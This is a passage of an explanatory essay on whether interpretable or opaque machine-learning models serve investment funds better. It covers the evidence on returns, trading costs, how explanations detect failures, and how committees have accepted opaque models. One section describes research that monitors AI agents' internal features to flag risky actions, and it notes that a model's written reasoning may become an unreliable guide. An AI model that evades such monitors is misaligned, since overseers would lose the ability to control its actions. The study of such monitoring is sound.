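Guo and colleagues also show that double descent occurs even when the inputs have no predictive power, so an error that falls as the model grows is not evidence that the model is learning. They suggest measuring complexity by "effective degrees of freedom", roughly how strongly the fitted values respond to the data. A model with 1,000 predictors and a very large penalty has about one effective degree of freedom, while a regression with 15 predictors, an intercept and no penalty has 16. The number of coefficients is therefore a poor guide to whether someone could describe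 a model briefly.

In *Overparametrized models with posterior drift*, Coqueret and Laguerre (2026) studied what happens when the relation between inputs and returns changes after training. They repeated the market-timing test over separate 15-year periods. The strategy earned about 4% a month over the full sample, but 0.5% in 1975–1989 and 7% in 2005–2019. Changing the multiplier in step 2 of the recipe for random features could make the results steadier, but only by pushing the average return towards zero. Kelly and colleagues had reported that their results were generally insensitive to this setting.

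The strong recent performance seems to contradict Nagel, who found few gains after the 1970s. Much of the difference may arise because Nagel excluded returns due to market exposure, while Coqueret and Laguerre's figures appear to include them.

Laguerre (2026), in *Is sophistication a panacea?*, is more favourable to random features. He found that they beat a forecast of zero when the signal is strong enough, but only if the penalty is above a minimum. The signal has to be stronger when the relation drifts, and if it weakens after training, adding features makes the distortion worse. Portfolios that used his estimate of the minimum penalty did substantially better than a short-term reversal strategy. His results support large models with heavy penalties, but not the nearly unpenalised version that Nagel tested.

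### How Kelly and his co-authors reply

Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, say the criticisms have "little bearing" on the original theory or findings. Part of the dispute is over what counts as a complex model. Daniel Buncic of Stockholm Business School found that the advantage of large models disappears if the researcher averages the forecasts from many random draws before measuring performance. Kelly and Malamud reply that an average of many small models is in effect a large model, so his test compares complex models with each other. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the claim that complex models perform better harder to test.

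They also ran a placebo test with artificial inputs that were as persistent as the real ones, and the strategy stopped working. Nagel thinks volatility timing is half the explanation, so this result would count against him only if persistence were all that mattered. He says the artificial inputs had constant volatility, which removed the volatility timing from the test. His argument is stronger on this point because his own test kept the timing and the strategy still worked.

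A newer reply concerns how much predictability there is to find. Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, start from the fact that a flexible model fitted to a short, noisy sample adds noise of its own to the forecasts. The size of this effect, L, can be calculated from the inputs alone. If nothing were predictable, the out-of-sample R² would be about −L. A better score than that implies that there is some signal, partly hidden by the noise:

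true R² ≥ (measured R² + L) / (1 + L)

Slides also titled *Limits To (Machine) Learning* give an example with L = 0.25 and a measured R² of −5%. A useless model should have scored −25%, which is 0.20 lower, so the true R² must be at least 0.20 / 1.25, or 16%.

Chen and colleagues estimate that the true R² for US market returns is 20% or more, although the measured R² was negative. By the Campbell–Thompson formula, an investor who knew the true relation could raise an annual Sharpe ratio from 0.5 to about 1.8 by timing a single index. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that predictability this strong would seriously challenge standard asset-pricing theory.

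I find the figure hard to believe, partly because the bound assumes that the noise in returns has constant volatility, while real markets have calm and turbulent periods. If a model puts more weight on past returns from calm periods, as Nagel showed for the market-timing model, its forecasts contain less noise than L implies, and the formula would overstate predictability.

Even a correct bound would not show that today's complex models earn more than readable ones, because it describes what someone who knew the true relation could forecast, and an investor with a limited sample doesn't know that relation. The bound does weaken one argument against complexity, that a negative R² proves there is nothing to predict. In one example, the formula implied that changes in the Treasury-bill rate were 10% predictable after allowing for simple persistence, and the best nonlinear model reached that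 level.

### What is left after trading

Most of the Sharpe ratios above exclude trading costs. In *Machine Learning versus Economic Restrictions* (2023), Doron Avramov, Si Cheng and Lior Metzker found that deep-learning strategies made much of their profit in stocks that are hard to trade and in volatile markets. Excluding the smallest and most financially distressed companies reduced profits considerably, and trading costs reduced them further because the strategies traded often and took extreme positions. Long positions remained profitable, though, including in recent years.

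A rough formula shows how much costs can matter:

Sharpe ratio after costs = Sharpe ratio before costs − (12 × monthly turnover × cost per dollar traded) / annual volatility

In the benchmark study by Gu and colleagues, the four-layer network has a Sharpe ratio of 1.35 and a turnover of roughly 120% a month, while the model that fits a separate curve to each characteristic has a Sharpe ratio of 0.76. This comparison assumes that both have a volatility of 20% a year and that the curve model has half the network's turnover.

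| Cost per dollar traded | Network | Separate curves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 0.76 |
| 0.1% | 1.28 | 0.72 |
| 0.5% | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| 1.0% | 0.63 | 0.40 |

On these assumptions, trading costs narrow the network's lead but don't eliminate it until they reach about 1.6% per dollar traded, far more than large companies' shares usually cost to trade. The calculation overstates the lead if much of it comes from small companies, whose shares cost more to trade. A large fund would also face higher costs because its own trades move prices against it.

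According to AQR's summary, *Machine Learning and the Implementable Efficient Frontier* (2022) found that models that ignore trading costs rely too much on short-lived signals and earn poor returns after those costs. Portfolios designed to account for trading costs did better. A fund would want to account for them in a readable model too before comparing it with a less readable one.

A ban on short selling affects market-timing and stock-selection strategies differently. The market-timing model rarely shorted the market, and ruling out short positions raised its Sharpe ratio from 0.47 to 0.54 with 12 months of data. Stock-selection models sell short about as much as they buy. In the benchmark study, those short positions roughly broke even after 2000, so a fund without them would have given up little average return in recent decades. But it would have lost their protection when the whole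 market fell.

### Readable and opaque models on the same data

Sharpe ratios from different studies are weak evidence about whether readable models give up returns. The plain linear model in the transformer study reached 3.60, more than twice the 1.35 of the best network in the benchmark study, because the two studies used different stocks, years, inputs and ways of building portfolios. The large factor model's 3.7 and the transformer's 4.57 are also hard to compare, since the factor model trained on 360 months at a time and the transformer on 60.

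Comparisons within a study are more informative:

| Comparison | Readable model | Opaque model |
|---|---|---|
| Market timing, 12 months of training | 0.46 (penalised linear) | 0.47 (12,000 features) |
| Market timing, 120 months of training | 0.49 (penalised linear) | 0.41 (12,000 features) |
| Benchmark study, US stocks | 0.76 (separate curves) | 1.35 (four-layer network) |
| Five characteristics, US stocks | 0.8 (six factors) | More than twice as high (nonlinear factors) |
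| Transformer study, all but the tiniest companies | 3.60 (plain linear) | 4.57 (transformer) |
| Transformer study, largest companies | 1.15 (plain linear) | 1.84 (transformer) |
| Annual forecasts, after costs | 1.11 (analyst bottleneck) | 0.77 (ordinary network) |

Some of the models described as readable are only partly so. The plain linear model in the transformer study has 132 coefficients that change every month, and much of the analyst bottleneck is opaque.

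Readable models timed the market almost as well as opaque ones. In choosing stocks, the simple models gave up between a fifth and somewhat more than half of the Sharpe ratio, before costs. AQR's estimate that machine learning improves on a linear approach by 50% to 100% is within that range. The analyst bottleneck is the exception, but its test was short, and the opaque model it was compared with was an ordinary network that may not have been the best available.

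The simple models in the stock rows also lack interactions, so the table partly measures what is lost by leaving those out. Some readable models, such as panel trees, do include interactions and might lose less.

The result for the largest companies matters most to a big fund. An ordinary deep network reached a Sharpe ratio of only 1.18 on those companies. A fund that holds only large companies would have lost almost nothing by choosing the linear model over an ordinary network, but it would have lost more than a third of the transformer's Sharpe ratio by choosing the linear model over the transformer.

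## Whether explanations help to catch a failing model

A manager may prefer an interpretable model even if an opaque one earns more, hoping to notice sooner when the model stops working. Detecting a failure from returns alone is very slow.

### How slowly returns reveal a failure

The expected t-statistic of a track record is roughly

t = Sharpe ratio × √years

A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 needs about four years on average to reach a t-statistic of 2, and one with a ratio of 0.5 needs sixteen. About half of such strategies will still be below 2 after that time.

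| True Sharpe ratio | Years to an expected t of 2 | Years for an 80% chance of t above 2 | Chance of a losing year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 32 | 31% |
| 1.0 | 4 | 8 | 16% |
| 1.35 (four-layer network, before costs) | 2.2 | 4.4 | 9% |
| 2.0 | 1 | 2 | 2% |

Measuring returns daily instead of monthly gives a better estimate of volatility but not of the average return, because the precision of the average depends on how long a period the data cover.

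It takes just as long to detect from returns that a model has lost its edge. If the model's true annual Sharpe ratio falls from 1 to 0, its track record takes about four years on average to fall two standard errors below the manager's expectation. If the ratio falls only to 0.5, this takes sixteen years. A decline by half is common, since published predictors earned only about half their original returns after the sample periods in which they were found.

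A single losing year is weak evidence that a model has broken. Suppose a model with a Sharpe ratio of 1 has a 5% chance of having broken before the year began. A working model loses money in 16% of years and a broken one in 50%, so a losing year raises the chance that the model is broken from 5% to about 14%.

Suppose the manager also checks the model's explanations, and the check raises an alarm for 60% of broken models and 20% of working ones. An alarm then raises the probability that the model is broken from 14% to 33%. That is about as much evidence as two years of returns would give for this strategy, or nearly nine years for one with a ratio of 0.5. Even a mediocre check would be useful, especially for weak strategies. But a check that raises an alarm as often for working models as for broken ones is useless, even if its charts look sensible.

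### Watching the credits for drift

SHAP values don't depend on the returns stocks earn after the prediction, so a network with fixed weights would assign momentum the same values even if high-momentum stocks stopped outperforming.

*Predicting Market Troughs* (2025) split its test data into two halves, found nearly identical SHAP rankings in both, and called this strong evidence that the economic relationships behind the model still held. But the rankings would have looked the same if those relationships had broken down, as long as the distribution of the inputs had not changed.

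Credits can reveal a change in the inputs. *Explanation Shift* (2023) gives an example in which each input looks unchanged on its own. Suppose the forecast is 0.4m + 0.2v, where momentum m and volatility v average zero, have equal variance and were unrelated in the training data. Their correlation then rises to 0.5. For a stock with both scores at 1, the conditional SHAP credit for momentum falls from 0.40 to 0.35, and the credit for volatility rises from 0.20 to 0.25. The interventional credits, which most researchers use, stay at 0.40 and 0.20, so a manager who tracked those for this stock would miss the change in correlation.

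*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) proposes monitoring a model through the distribution of its feature attributions before the true outcomes are known. Other work uses attributions for diagnosis. *DriftGuard* (2026) looks for the causes of drift in supply-chain forecasts, and *ShapShift* (2026) traces a change in a model's average prediction to changes in particular subgroups.

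Much of this research addresses models whose outcomes take a long time to observe. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults, so it needs some other sign that its model is failing. A fund can check its forecast of next month's returns within a month, but returns are mostly noise, which makes it hard to tell a failing model from bad luck.

Attributions can also fail to reveal problems when the inputs do change. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026, *FMMO*) tested random forests and boosted trees trained on data about criminal justice, credit and household spending. They added noise to the inputs without retraining the models, then compared the most important inputs before and after. SHAP rankings sometimes stayed stable while the models became unreliable. In some cases, false positives rose sharply for protected groups but the attributions did not change.

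The proposed remedy is to run four checks and audit the model if any of them raises an alarm. This catches more failures but also raises more false alarms. If four independent checks each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%.

Refitting a model makes its attributions respond to new returns, because the new weights depend on those returns. But one more year has little influence on a model trained on decades of data, and changing only the random seed can change a network's top inputs. A manager would have to check whether attributions change more between years than between seeds before treating a change as a warning.

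Crediting each input with a share of the Sharpe ratio relies on returns, so it can show that an input has stopped earning money. But detecting this takes at least as long as it would from the track record. If a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 combines ten equally good, independent signals, each signal has a ratio of 0.32. If one stops working, it would take about forty years of that signal's returns to detect the failure. One of the ten will also look much worse than the others by luck.

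### Data faults, leaks and unintended bets

Explanations are more useful for faults inside the firm, which can show up in days. Suppose a data vendor reverses the sign of a field by mistake. The ranks still run evenly from −1 to +1, so a range check misses the error, and the field's average absolute credit hardly changes. But the field's credit for individual stocks suddenly switches sign. Comparing each stock's rank with last month's would also catch this, without using explanations.

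Credits help show which data problems matter. With 920 inputs, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate flags about 46 of them every month even when nothing is wrong. Credits let the manager start with the few flagged inputs that move the forecasts most. They are less likely to help with an error outside the forecasting model, such as the coding error in the risk model at AXA Rosenberg, a quantitative manager.

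Leaked future data often produces results that are too good. Demirbaga and Xu's R² of 76% is an example, although their SHAP ranking looked sensible. A small leak that raised R² from 0.4% to 0.6% would not look suspicious, but a manager might notice that one accounting figure ranked surprisingly high and ask when the company published it. If the database had replaced many original figures with later corrections, the leak would be spread over dozens of inputs, and none would stand out.

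The quickest way to find an unintended industry bet is to add up the portfolio's weights by industry, which requires no access to the model. The credit that an explanation assigns to each input can then help to show where the bet came from. If the fund holds many utilities because the network predicts higher returns for stocks with high dividends, the manager can instead compare each stock's dividend with others in its industry.

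After a loss, credits can help separate a fault in the model from a bad period for the whole strategy. Suppose the credits show that the fund lost money on positions it held for their momentum. If a plain momentum portfolio also lost money, the network probably did what its designers intended. If the plain portfolio made money, they should look for a mistake. But this comparison can't show whether the loss is temporary or permanent, a problem that value managers also faced after 2017.

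### Using explanations to improve the model

Demirbaga and Xu report large improvements in forecasts and investment performance after using LIME and SHAP to refine their models. Such gains are meaningful only if the refinements were chosen without using the data that measured them. Test data had probably leaked into their model, so the gains are weak evidence that the explanations helped.

Even without a leak, picking the best of several refinements makes a model look better than it is. Suppose a researcher tests 20 equally good versions of a model on the same ten years of data. If the versions' returns have a pairwise correlation of 0.9, the best version's Sharpe ratio will exceed the average by about 0.19 through luck alone.

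In the study by Goulet Coulombe and colleagues, short-term reversal inputs reduced the Sharpe ratio by 0.13 after 2002. A manager would naturally want to remove them, but reporting a better result for the same years would be using hindsight. A fair test needs three periods: one to train the model, a second to compute the credits and choose the refinement, and a third to measure the result once.

### What people do with explanations

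An explanation also has to help the person reading it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether it does in four experiments with 3,800 members of the public.

In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments. Most of them saw forecasts from a linear regression with two or eight inputs, but only some of these people could see the coefficients. Everyone with a model saw the same forecasts for the same apartments. People who could see the coefficients of a two-input model were better at predicting its forecasts, but they did not follow its good forecasts more closely.

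One test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its forecast was far too high. Participants who could see the model's coefficients corrected this forecast less than those who couldn't. The result was the same when the experiment was repeated with 750 new participants and lower apartment prices.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload. When a later experiment included a note that the apartment was unusual, the difference between the groups practically disappeared. People who could see the coefficients also did better when they had to write down their own estimates before seeing the model. An investment firm could copy both ideas by flagging unusual stocks automatically and asking committee members for their own view before they see the model.

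Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied a problem closer to leaked data. They trained image models on X-rays and on dog photographs after planting a false clue in one category, such as a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background. They then checked whether explanations could distinguish defective models, which relied on the clue, from sound ones that ignored it.

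Heat maps of influential pixels highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but often also when the model ignored it. On a scale where 1 means the heat map points exactly to the tag, one method scored 0.71 for the defective dog model and 0.76 for the sound one, so it would have been useless for detecting the defect. All the heat-map methods performed poorly on the blurred background, which is the closest parallel to a leak spread thinly over many inputs.

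Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend the dog model for use. The table shows the median answers on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Defective model, no warning | Sound model, warned about false clues | Defective model, warned about false clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
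| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had been warned and saw named concepts rejected the defective model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the explanations were ineffective when people didn't know what to look for. That is slightly harsh, since people who saw heat maps or named concepts without a warning still rated the defective model a point lower than the sound one. But a rating of 3 would not stop many firms from using a model. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replied that some explanations may detect false clues that people don't know to look for.

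Neither experiment tested finance professionals. A committee has more training and time than people paid $2.50 for an online task, but its task is harder. Most people can see that a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms is odd, but few could tell by looking that a forecast of 1.2% for next month is too high. Adebayo and colleagues were unsure whether their results extend beyond images to data such as time series. Return models have named inputs, so an obvious leak is easier to spot than a strange patch of pixels. The practical lesson is probably to list suspected faults first and test for each one.

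### Reading a language model before it acts

Some firms are trying to catch failures by examining what happens inside a model. This work mostly concerns language models, which investors use to read news and company reports. According to Risk.net's *The MIT professor giving LLMs a ‘brain scan’*, the difficulty of interpreting these models often limits their use.

In *Beyond the Black Box: Interpretability of LLMs in Finance* (2025), Hariom Tatsat and Ariye Shater, two quantitative analysts at Barclays, used a sparse autoencoder. This tool translates the numbers inside a language model into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers can label many of the features by looking at the text that activates them most. Tatsat and Shater fed such features into a decision tree that predicted from headlines whether a share price would rise or fall. They also built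 a simple warning system. If two finance-related features accounted for less than 20% of the total activity, the system looked up official documents before answering.

Their 2026 paper, *Beyond the Black Box: Interpretability of Agentic AI Tool Use*, applies the idea to AI agents, which can take actions such as placing a trade or sending a message. Just before each action, one classifier uses the features to predict whether the agent needs an outside tool, and another rates the action as low, medium or high risk. Mannix (2026), in *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue*, describes the system as a research setup.

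With OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B, the first classifier was right 75% of the time and the second 90%. However, 89% of the actions were low-risk, so a monitor that labelled every action low-risk would have scored nearly as well as the second. The classifier identified 49 of the 69 high-risk actions and labelled 17 others low-risk.

Tatsat and Shater also trained classifiers directly on the model's internal numbers, without translating them into readable features. These classifiers scored higher, at 82% for tool need and 94% for risk. Tatsat and Shater still prefer the readable version because an auditor can see which features triggered a warning. Some of those features make sense, such as one for passwords, but the strongest features for risk also included one labelled "motivation / overcoming challenges".

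When tested on a second set of tasks without retraining, the readable risk classifier was correct only 47% of the time. In one trading example, it rated all five steps high-risk, including looking up account information. A firm would have to recalibrate the classifier for its own tools.

The case for this kind of monitoring may get stronger. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, worry that a model's written reasoning will become a less reliable guide as models solve more problems without it. The same concern applies to funds that let an agent place orders.

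Tatsat and Shater's method is harder to apply to a network that forecasts returns. They could label thousands of actions as risky or safe and train a classifier on them. A fund would need many examples of months in which its model was about to fail, and it would have to identify most of them from noisy returns.

### Safeguards that need no explanation

A firm can use safeguards to limit the damage from a failing model without understanding the model. These safeguards matter more when systems act faster than people can check them. Banking Exchange reports that Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England considers it unrealistic to rely on a person to review every action by an AI agent.

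Position limits are the simplest safeguard. If no holding exceeds 0.5% of the fund, a company that goes bankrupt loses the fund at most 0.5%. But 200 such holdings can all fall for the same reason, so the firm also needs limits on borrowing and on exposure to industries and common factors. Stress tests estimate what the current portfolio would lose in, say, a repeat of 2008. They require only the list of holdings, but if a network replaces most of the portfolio every month, the firm must repeat them monthly.

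A challenger is a simpler model that the firm runs alongside the main one. Comparing their returns can reveal a failure much sooner than watching the main model alone, because market movements that affect both cancel out. Suppose both have a volatility of 10% a year, their returns have a correlation of 0.8, and the network normally earns 5 percentage points a year more. The difference between their returns has a volatility of 6.3%. If the network loses its advantage, the shortfall in that difference takes about 6.4 years to reach two standard errors, compared with 16 years for the network's own returns. The correlation is realistic, since the transformer of Kelly and colleagues had a correlation of 0.76 with a plain linear model. But if both models rely on momentum and momentum stops working, they will fail together and the comparison won't detect it.

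An automatic shut-off stops trading after a set loss. The table gives the average number of years before the shut-off is triggered in a fund with 10% annual volatility, assuming normally distributed returns and continuous monitoring. Losses are measured from the fund's previous peak, relative to Treasury bills.

| Loss that triggers the shut-off | Working model, Sharpe ratio 1 | Working model, Sharpe ratio 0.5 | Broken model, Sharpe ratio 0 |
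|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 years | 1.4 years | 1 year |
| 20% | 25 years | 9 years | 4 years |
| 30% | 198 years | 32 years | 9 years |

A 10% limit shuts down a broken model after a year on average, but it also shuts down working ones after only 1.4 to 2.2 years. A 20% limit distinguishes them much better when the strategy is strong, but it takes four years on average to shut down a broken model. The shut-off depends on the same noisy returns as the track record, so it has the same statistical weakness. It does cap the loss, provided prices don't jump past the limit and nobody can secretly alter the system, as an employee did with models at the hedge fund Two Sigma.

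After a model is shut off, the manager has to decide whether to restart it. An explanation may be most useful then, because the manager has a specific loss to investigate and time to do it. The manager can look for faulty data, check which inputs drove the losing positions and compare those positions with simple versions of the same strategies. If these checks find nothing, the manager still won't know whether the loss was bad luck or the model has stopped working.

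## What investment committees and clients have accepted

A manager who restarts a model after a loss still needs investors willing to stay. Pension funds, endowments and other large investors (institutional allocators) mostly hire outside managers and decide how much money each one gets. Their staff study a manager, often with a consultant's help, and make a recommendation, which an investment committee approves or rejects. Asset managers have their own committees, which decide whether a new model may trade clients' money. An opaque model therefore usually needs approval from two groups of people who didn't build it.

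### Why committees want reasons

Committee members invest other people's money and have to defend their choices to the beneficiaries. Many public pension plans pay a fixed benefit whatever the fund earns, so losses fall largely on public employers and taxpayers, and the board also has to answer to politicians.

Committee members are also more likely to be blamed for approving a strategy that loses money than for rejecting one that would have made money, because hardly anyone finds out about the missed gains. If nobody can explain the losing strategy, critics will ask why the committee approved it. Members may therefore want a reason to put on record, even if it doesn't improve returns.

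Knowing why a strategy should work can also help a committee decide whether to keep it through a period of poor returns. Suppose a pension fund employs ten managers with independent returns, each with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5. Over any three years, each manager has a 19% chance of earning less than Treasury bills, and there is an 88% chance that at least one of them will. The committee then has to decide whether to fire a manager who may have been unlucky, which would mean missing any recovery. A trend follower can say in advance which market conditions should hurt the strategy, and the committee can later check whether they occurred. With an unexplained model, the committee has little evidence besides the returns.

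### A consultant's questions

Consultants influence which managers a committee sees. Mercer's *Moving Beyond the AI Pitch* advises allocators to ask what problem the AI solves, which techniques and inputs it uses, and why the manager chose them over the alternatives. It also advises them to check for overfitting and for tests that used information from the future. Mercer expects managers to be able to explain the trade-offs between performance, interpretability and operational risk.

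A firm like AQR could probably answer all of these questions. Mercer asks for a "clear hypothesis" about how AI will improve the investment process, for example by finding new signals or cutting costs, while Lueck wants a hypothesis about why the market should move. A manager could satisfy Mercer by describing a network's inputs, showing how the firm tested it and comparing it with a regression, without giving a reason for any particular trade.

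### Models that firms held back

The best-known refusal came from the asset manager BlackRock. In November 2018 Stefano Pasquali, its head of liquidity research, told a conference that the firm had decided not to use two neural-network models. One forecast trading volume, and the other dealt with redemption risk, the danger that many clients withdraw their money at once. According to *BlackRock shelves unexplainable AI liquidity models*, neural networks had beaten other models in tests, but the researchers couldn't explain the output to senior management. "The senior people want to see something they can understand," Pasquali said.

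Neither model picked stocks. Volume is also much easier to forecast than returns, so BlackRock could have built a convincing record for the volume model fairly quickly, but the managers still wanted an explanation. They may have had good reason, because a liquidity model matters most in a crisis, when many investors sell at once. Good average results in mostly calm markets are a poor guide to how a network will behave then.

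BlackRock was open to some uses of machine learning. *BlackRock to use machine learning to gauge liquidity risk*, which seems to date from before the decision, describes a plan to estimate what it would cost to sell a fund's holdings if clients withdrew. *BlackRock, State Street, AB are making AI work in risk*, apparently a later article, describes risk managers at the three firms using AI for tasks such as checking how easily bonds will trade.

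JP Morgan launched a deep neural network in 2019 to place currency orders with as little effect on prices as possible, and used it for about four years despite its opacity. WatersTechnology's *JP Morgan pulls plug on deep learning model for FX algos* reports that the bank dropped the network because of its complexity and problems with interpreting data, and turned to simpler models that are easier to explain to clients. The blogger mrzepczynski (2023), in *ML in finance needs explainability or will fail*, inferred that the network had worked but was too hard to interpret. That may be right, but the bank's stated reasons don't establish how well the network performed.

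Bloomberg sells machine-learning estimates of how easily investors can trade securities. Some clients distrusted the estimates, but Bloomberg kept its models. It planned to publish more statistics to make the models easier to explain, according to *How Bloomberg got liquidity seekers to trust its machine learning models*.

All of these models dealt with trading or liquidity, so they are only indirect evidence about return models. Man Group's is a closer case.

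### Man Group's quarantine

Around 2012, engineers at Man Group's AHL unit built a system that found trading strategies by itself. It did very well in simulations, but the engineers couldn't explain its trades. Bloomberg's *The Massive Hedge Fund Betting on AI* (2017) reports that Man usually starts trading its most promising ideas within weeks, but Luke Ellis, then a member of the executive committee and later chief executive, and his colleagues kept this system in testing until 2014. Ellis was sure that big clients who had lost money would never be satisfied with an answer that began "I can't tell you why".

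Besides opacity, doubt that machine learning worked was an obstacle. In Bloomberg's *Hedge Funds Beware* (2016), AHL's Anthony Ledford recalled "quite a lot of internal resistance" from colleagues who were skeptical because machine learning had disappointed people for decades. Good results in trials eventually persuaded them. When a firm both doubts a model's results and can't explain them, it is hard to tell from outside which was the bigger reason to wait.

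The system left quarantine because of its trading results. Nick Granger, a senior portfolio manager, gave it a small amount of money from a portfolio he ran, then added more in stages, and it made a profit at each one. "It withstood everything we threw at it," he said. AHL's own account, in AIMA's *The rise of machine learning*, also dates the system's use in client programmes to early 2014.

Man's engineers also capped the system's exposure and volatility, and a person checked unusual trades before they went through. Another tool helped the engineers work out afterwards why the system had made certain decisions. Man was known for accepting opaque models, but according to *Man AHL investors profit from artificial intelligence* (2016), it was still using only seed capital for deep learning that year, although it already used client money for other machine learning.

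By 2015 AI was contributing roughly half the profits of the AHL Dimension fund, although it controlled only a small proportion of the assets. If that proportion was 20%, each dollar it managed earned four times as much as a dollar in the rest of the fund. An advantage that large was probably due partly to luck. In August 2015, for example, the system had one of its best days when it bet on a falling market and then bought after US shares had dropped about 3%.

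Clients were willing to invest. Dimension's assets more than quintupled between the start of 2014 and 2017, when it managed $5.1 billion, while Man's total assets grew by about 77%. The fund gained almost 15% in the three years to June 2017, or only about 4.8% a year, but that was almost double the hedge fund average.

This is the best evidence that clients will fund a strategy containing a model that its makers can't explain. But they may have accepted the opacity only because the fund had a good record and AI ran a small share of its money. Computer-driven funds were also the only part of the hedge fund industry to grow in 2016. And because the growth came in good years, it doesn't show what clients would do after a loss, which was Ellis's worry.

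Man's staff described the technology differently. Granger told Bloomberg that he found it satisfying not to know why the system made certain trades, and added, "Some people like that, some don't." Ledford wanted people to know that machine learning was not "some magic black box", according to IBTimes UK's *Hedge fund firm Man AHL cuts through the noise around machine learning*.

Investors also back firms that insist on reasons. Lueck's firm, Aspect, manages about $9 billion, according to AI Directory's *Martin Lueck warns hedge funds not to let AI run trading*.

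### Refusals that had other causes

Committees often turn down managers, usually for reasons unrelated to interpretability. It is hard to find a detailed public decision from 2025 or 2026 in which opacity affected whether a pension fund or consultant approved a return model. Decisions based on performance are easy to find. FIN News' *Hedge Funds* (2026) reports that a pension fund in the south-eastern United States ended a $1.9 billion mandate in international shares over poor performance. Earlier that year, according to FIN News, a Midwestern pension fund replaced an underperforming hedge fund manager, and a technology accelerator was looking to invest in AI-based hedge funds because it thought the biggest funds had been slow to adapt. The accelerator's interest shows some demand for AI funds, but not that an investor has examined an opaque model and accepted it.

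Poor performance can also stop an AI product before opacity becomes an issue. International Adviser describes a company that shelved the launch of a neural-network product after the algorithm did very well in rising markets, then very poorly when they turned down in February. The algorithm's decisions were hard to explain, but the company attributed the delay to the algorithm's losses. It said it didn't want to give neural networks "a bad rap" by launching too early.

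In 2014 CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, decided to stop investing in hedge funds. WatersTechnology's *Calpers Moves to Axe Hedge Funds* reports that the staff recommended the exit and the investment committee endorsed it, in line with the fund's written "investment beliefs". Ted Eliopoulos, the interim chief investment officer, cited the programme's complexity, its cost and the difficulty of making it large enough to matter at CalPERS. Complexity is related to opacity, but the decision covered the whole programme, not just the funds whose models people couldn't read.

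The problem of scale would affect many AI strategies too. If a $300 billion pension fund puts $100 million into a strategy that returns 10%, the fund's total return rises by about 0.003 percentage points. The committee could spend months trying to understand the model for almost no benefit. A larger investment might not help if most of the profit comes from small stocks.

Fees also matter to clients, who withdrew $112 billion from hedge funds in 2016 amid complaints about high fees and mediocre returns. Some new AI funds charged 1% a year plus 10% of profits, half the usual rates. If a fund earns 10% before fees, and the manager takes the percentage of profits after deducting the annual fee, the client keeps 8.1% at the lower rates and 6.4% at the usual ones. That advantage of 1.7 percentage points doesn't depend on whether the client understands how the model works.

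An index of 12 AI funds had not beaten the S&P 500 since 2011, though it did slightly better than hedge funds in general. Adam Duncan of Cambridge Associates, a consulting firm with more than 1,100 clients, told Bloomberg that AI was not "some sort of magic pixie dust", just better statistics for building predictive models. An allocator who takes that view can judge an AI fund like any other, on its returns, risks and fees.

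These cases can't show how many clients a manager loses because a strategy is opaque. A committee that fires a manager "for performance" might have been more patient with the same loss if it had understood the strategy. To find out, researchers would need to compare explained and unexplained strategies with similar losses and see which kept more of their clients.

### What firms report in surveys

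Surveys cover many more firms than these cases, but their respondents are mostly managers and banks, not the committees that hire them. Mercer's *AI is boosting asset managers’ investment operations* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 131 asset managers around the world. The most common barriers to wider use of AI were data quality or access (cited by 69%) and regulatory or compliance concerns (59%). The published summary has no separate figure for explainability, which some firms may have counted under compliance.

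In Funds Europe's *The AI limitation that keeps investment leaders awake at night* (2026), Daniele Grassi, who runs the AI company Axyon AI, put the black-box problem first among three worries that asset management leaders regularly mention. He cited Mercer's figures for the other two, data and regulation, but gave none for the black box. He thinks all three are becoming solvable, though as a vendor he has a commercial interest in that view.

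Fifty-five percent of the managers had built AI into at least one investment process, and 91% planned to use more of it. But only 5% let AI make investment recommendations or trades with full or partial autonomy. In an earlier Mercer survey, reported by InvestmentNews, 20% of the teams that used AI let it propose decisions they could overturn, while 56% said it informed their decisions.

Only 8% of the managers had measured an improvement in investment returns from AI, compared with 69% for operational efficiency. Most of the managers use AI mainly to automate tasks or help with research, so the 8% is a poor guide to what a return-forecasting network can earn. Still, a committee that hears about "AI-driven outperformance" has grounds to ask for the measurements before it considers whether the model can be explained.

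*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, asked directly how well firms understood the AI they used. Of the firms that used AI or planned to, 46% said they had only a "partial understanding" of the AI technologies they used, and 34% claimed a "complete understanding". The respondents were mostly banks and insurers, and at most 31 were investment firms.

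The regulators attribute the partial understanding largely to models bought from outside suppliers. A firm may not understand such a model because the supplier keeps it secret. The supplier could fix that by handing over the documents, but no document can explain a network whose own designers don't know how its inputs combine.

Many firms also described explainability as a constraint on their use of AI, though few called it a large one:

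| Constraint | Large | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, security and robustness | 19% | 32% | 30% |
| Shortage of talent | 25% | 32% | 24% |
| Transparency and explainability | 16% | 38% | 25% |
| Data protection and privacy rules | 23% | 29% | 10% |

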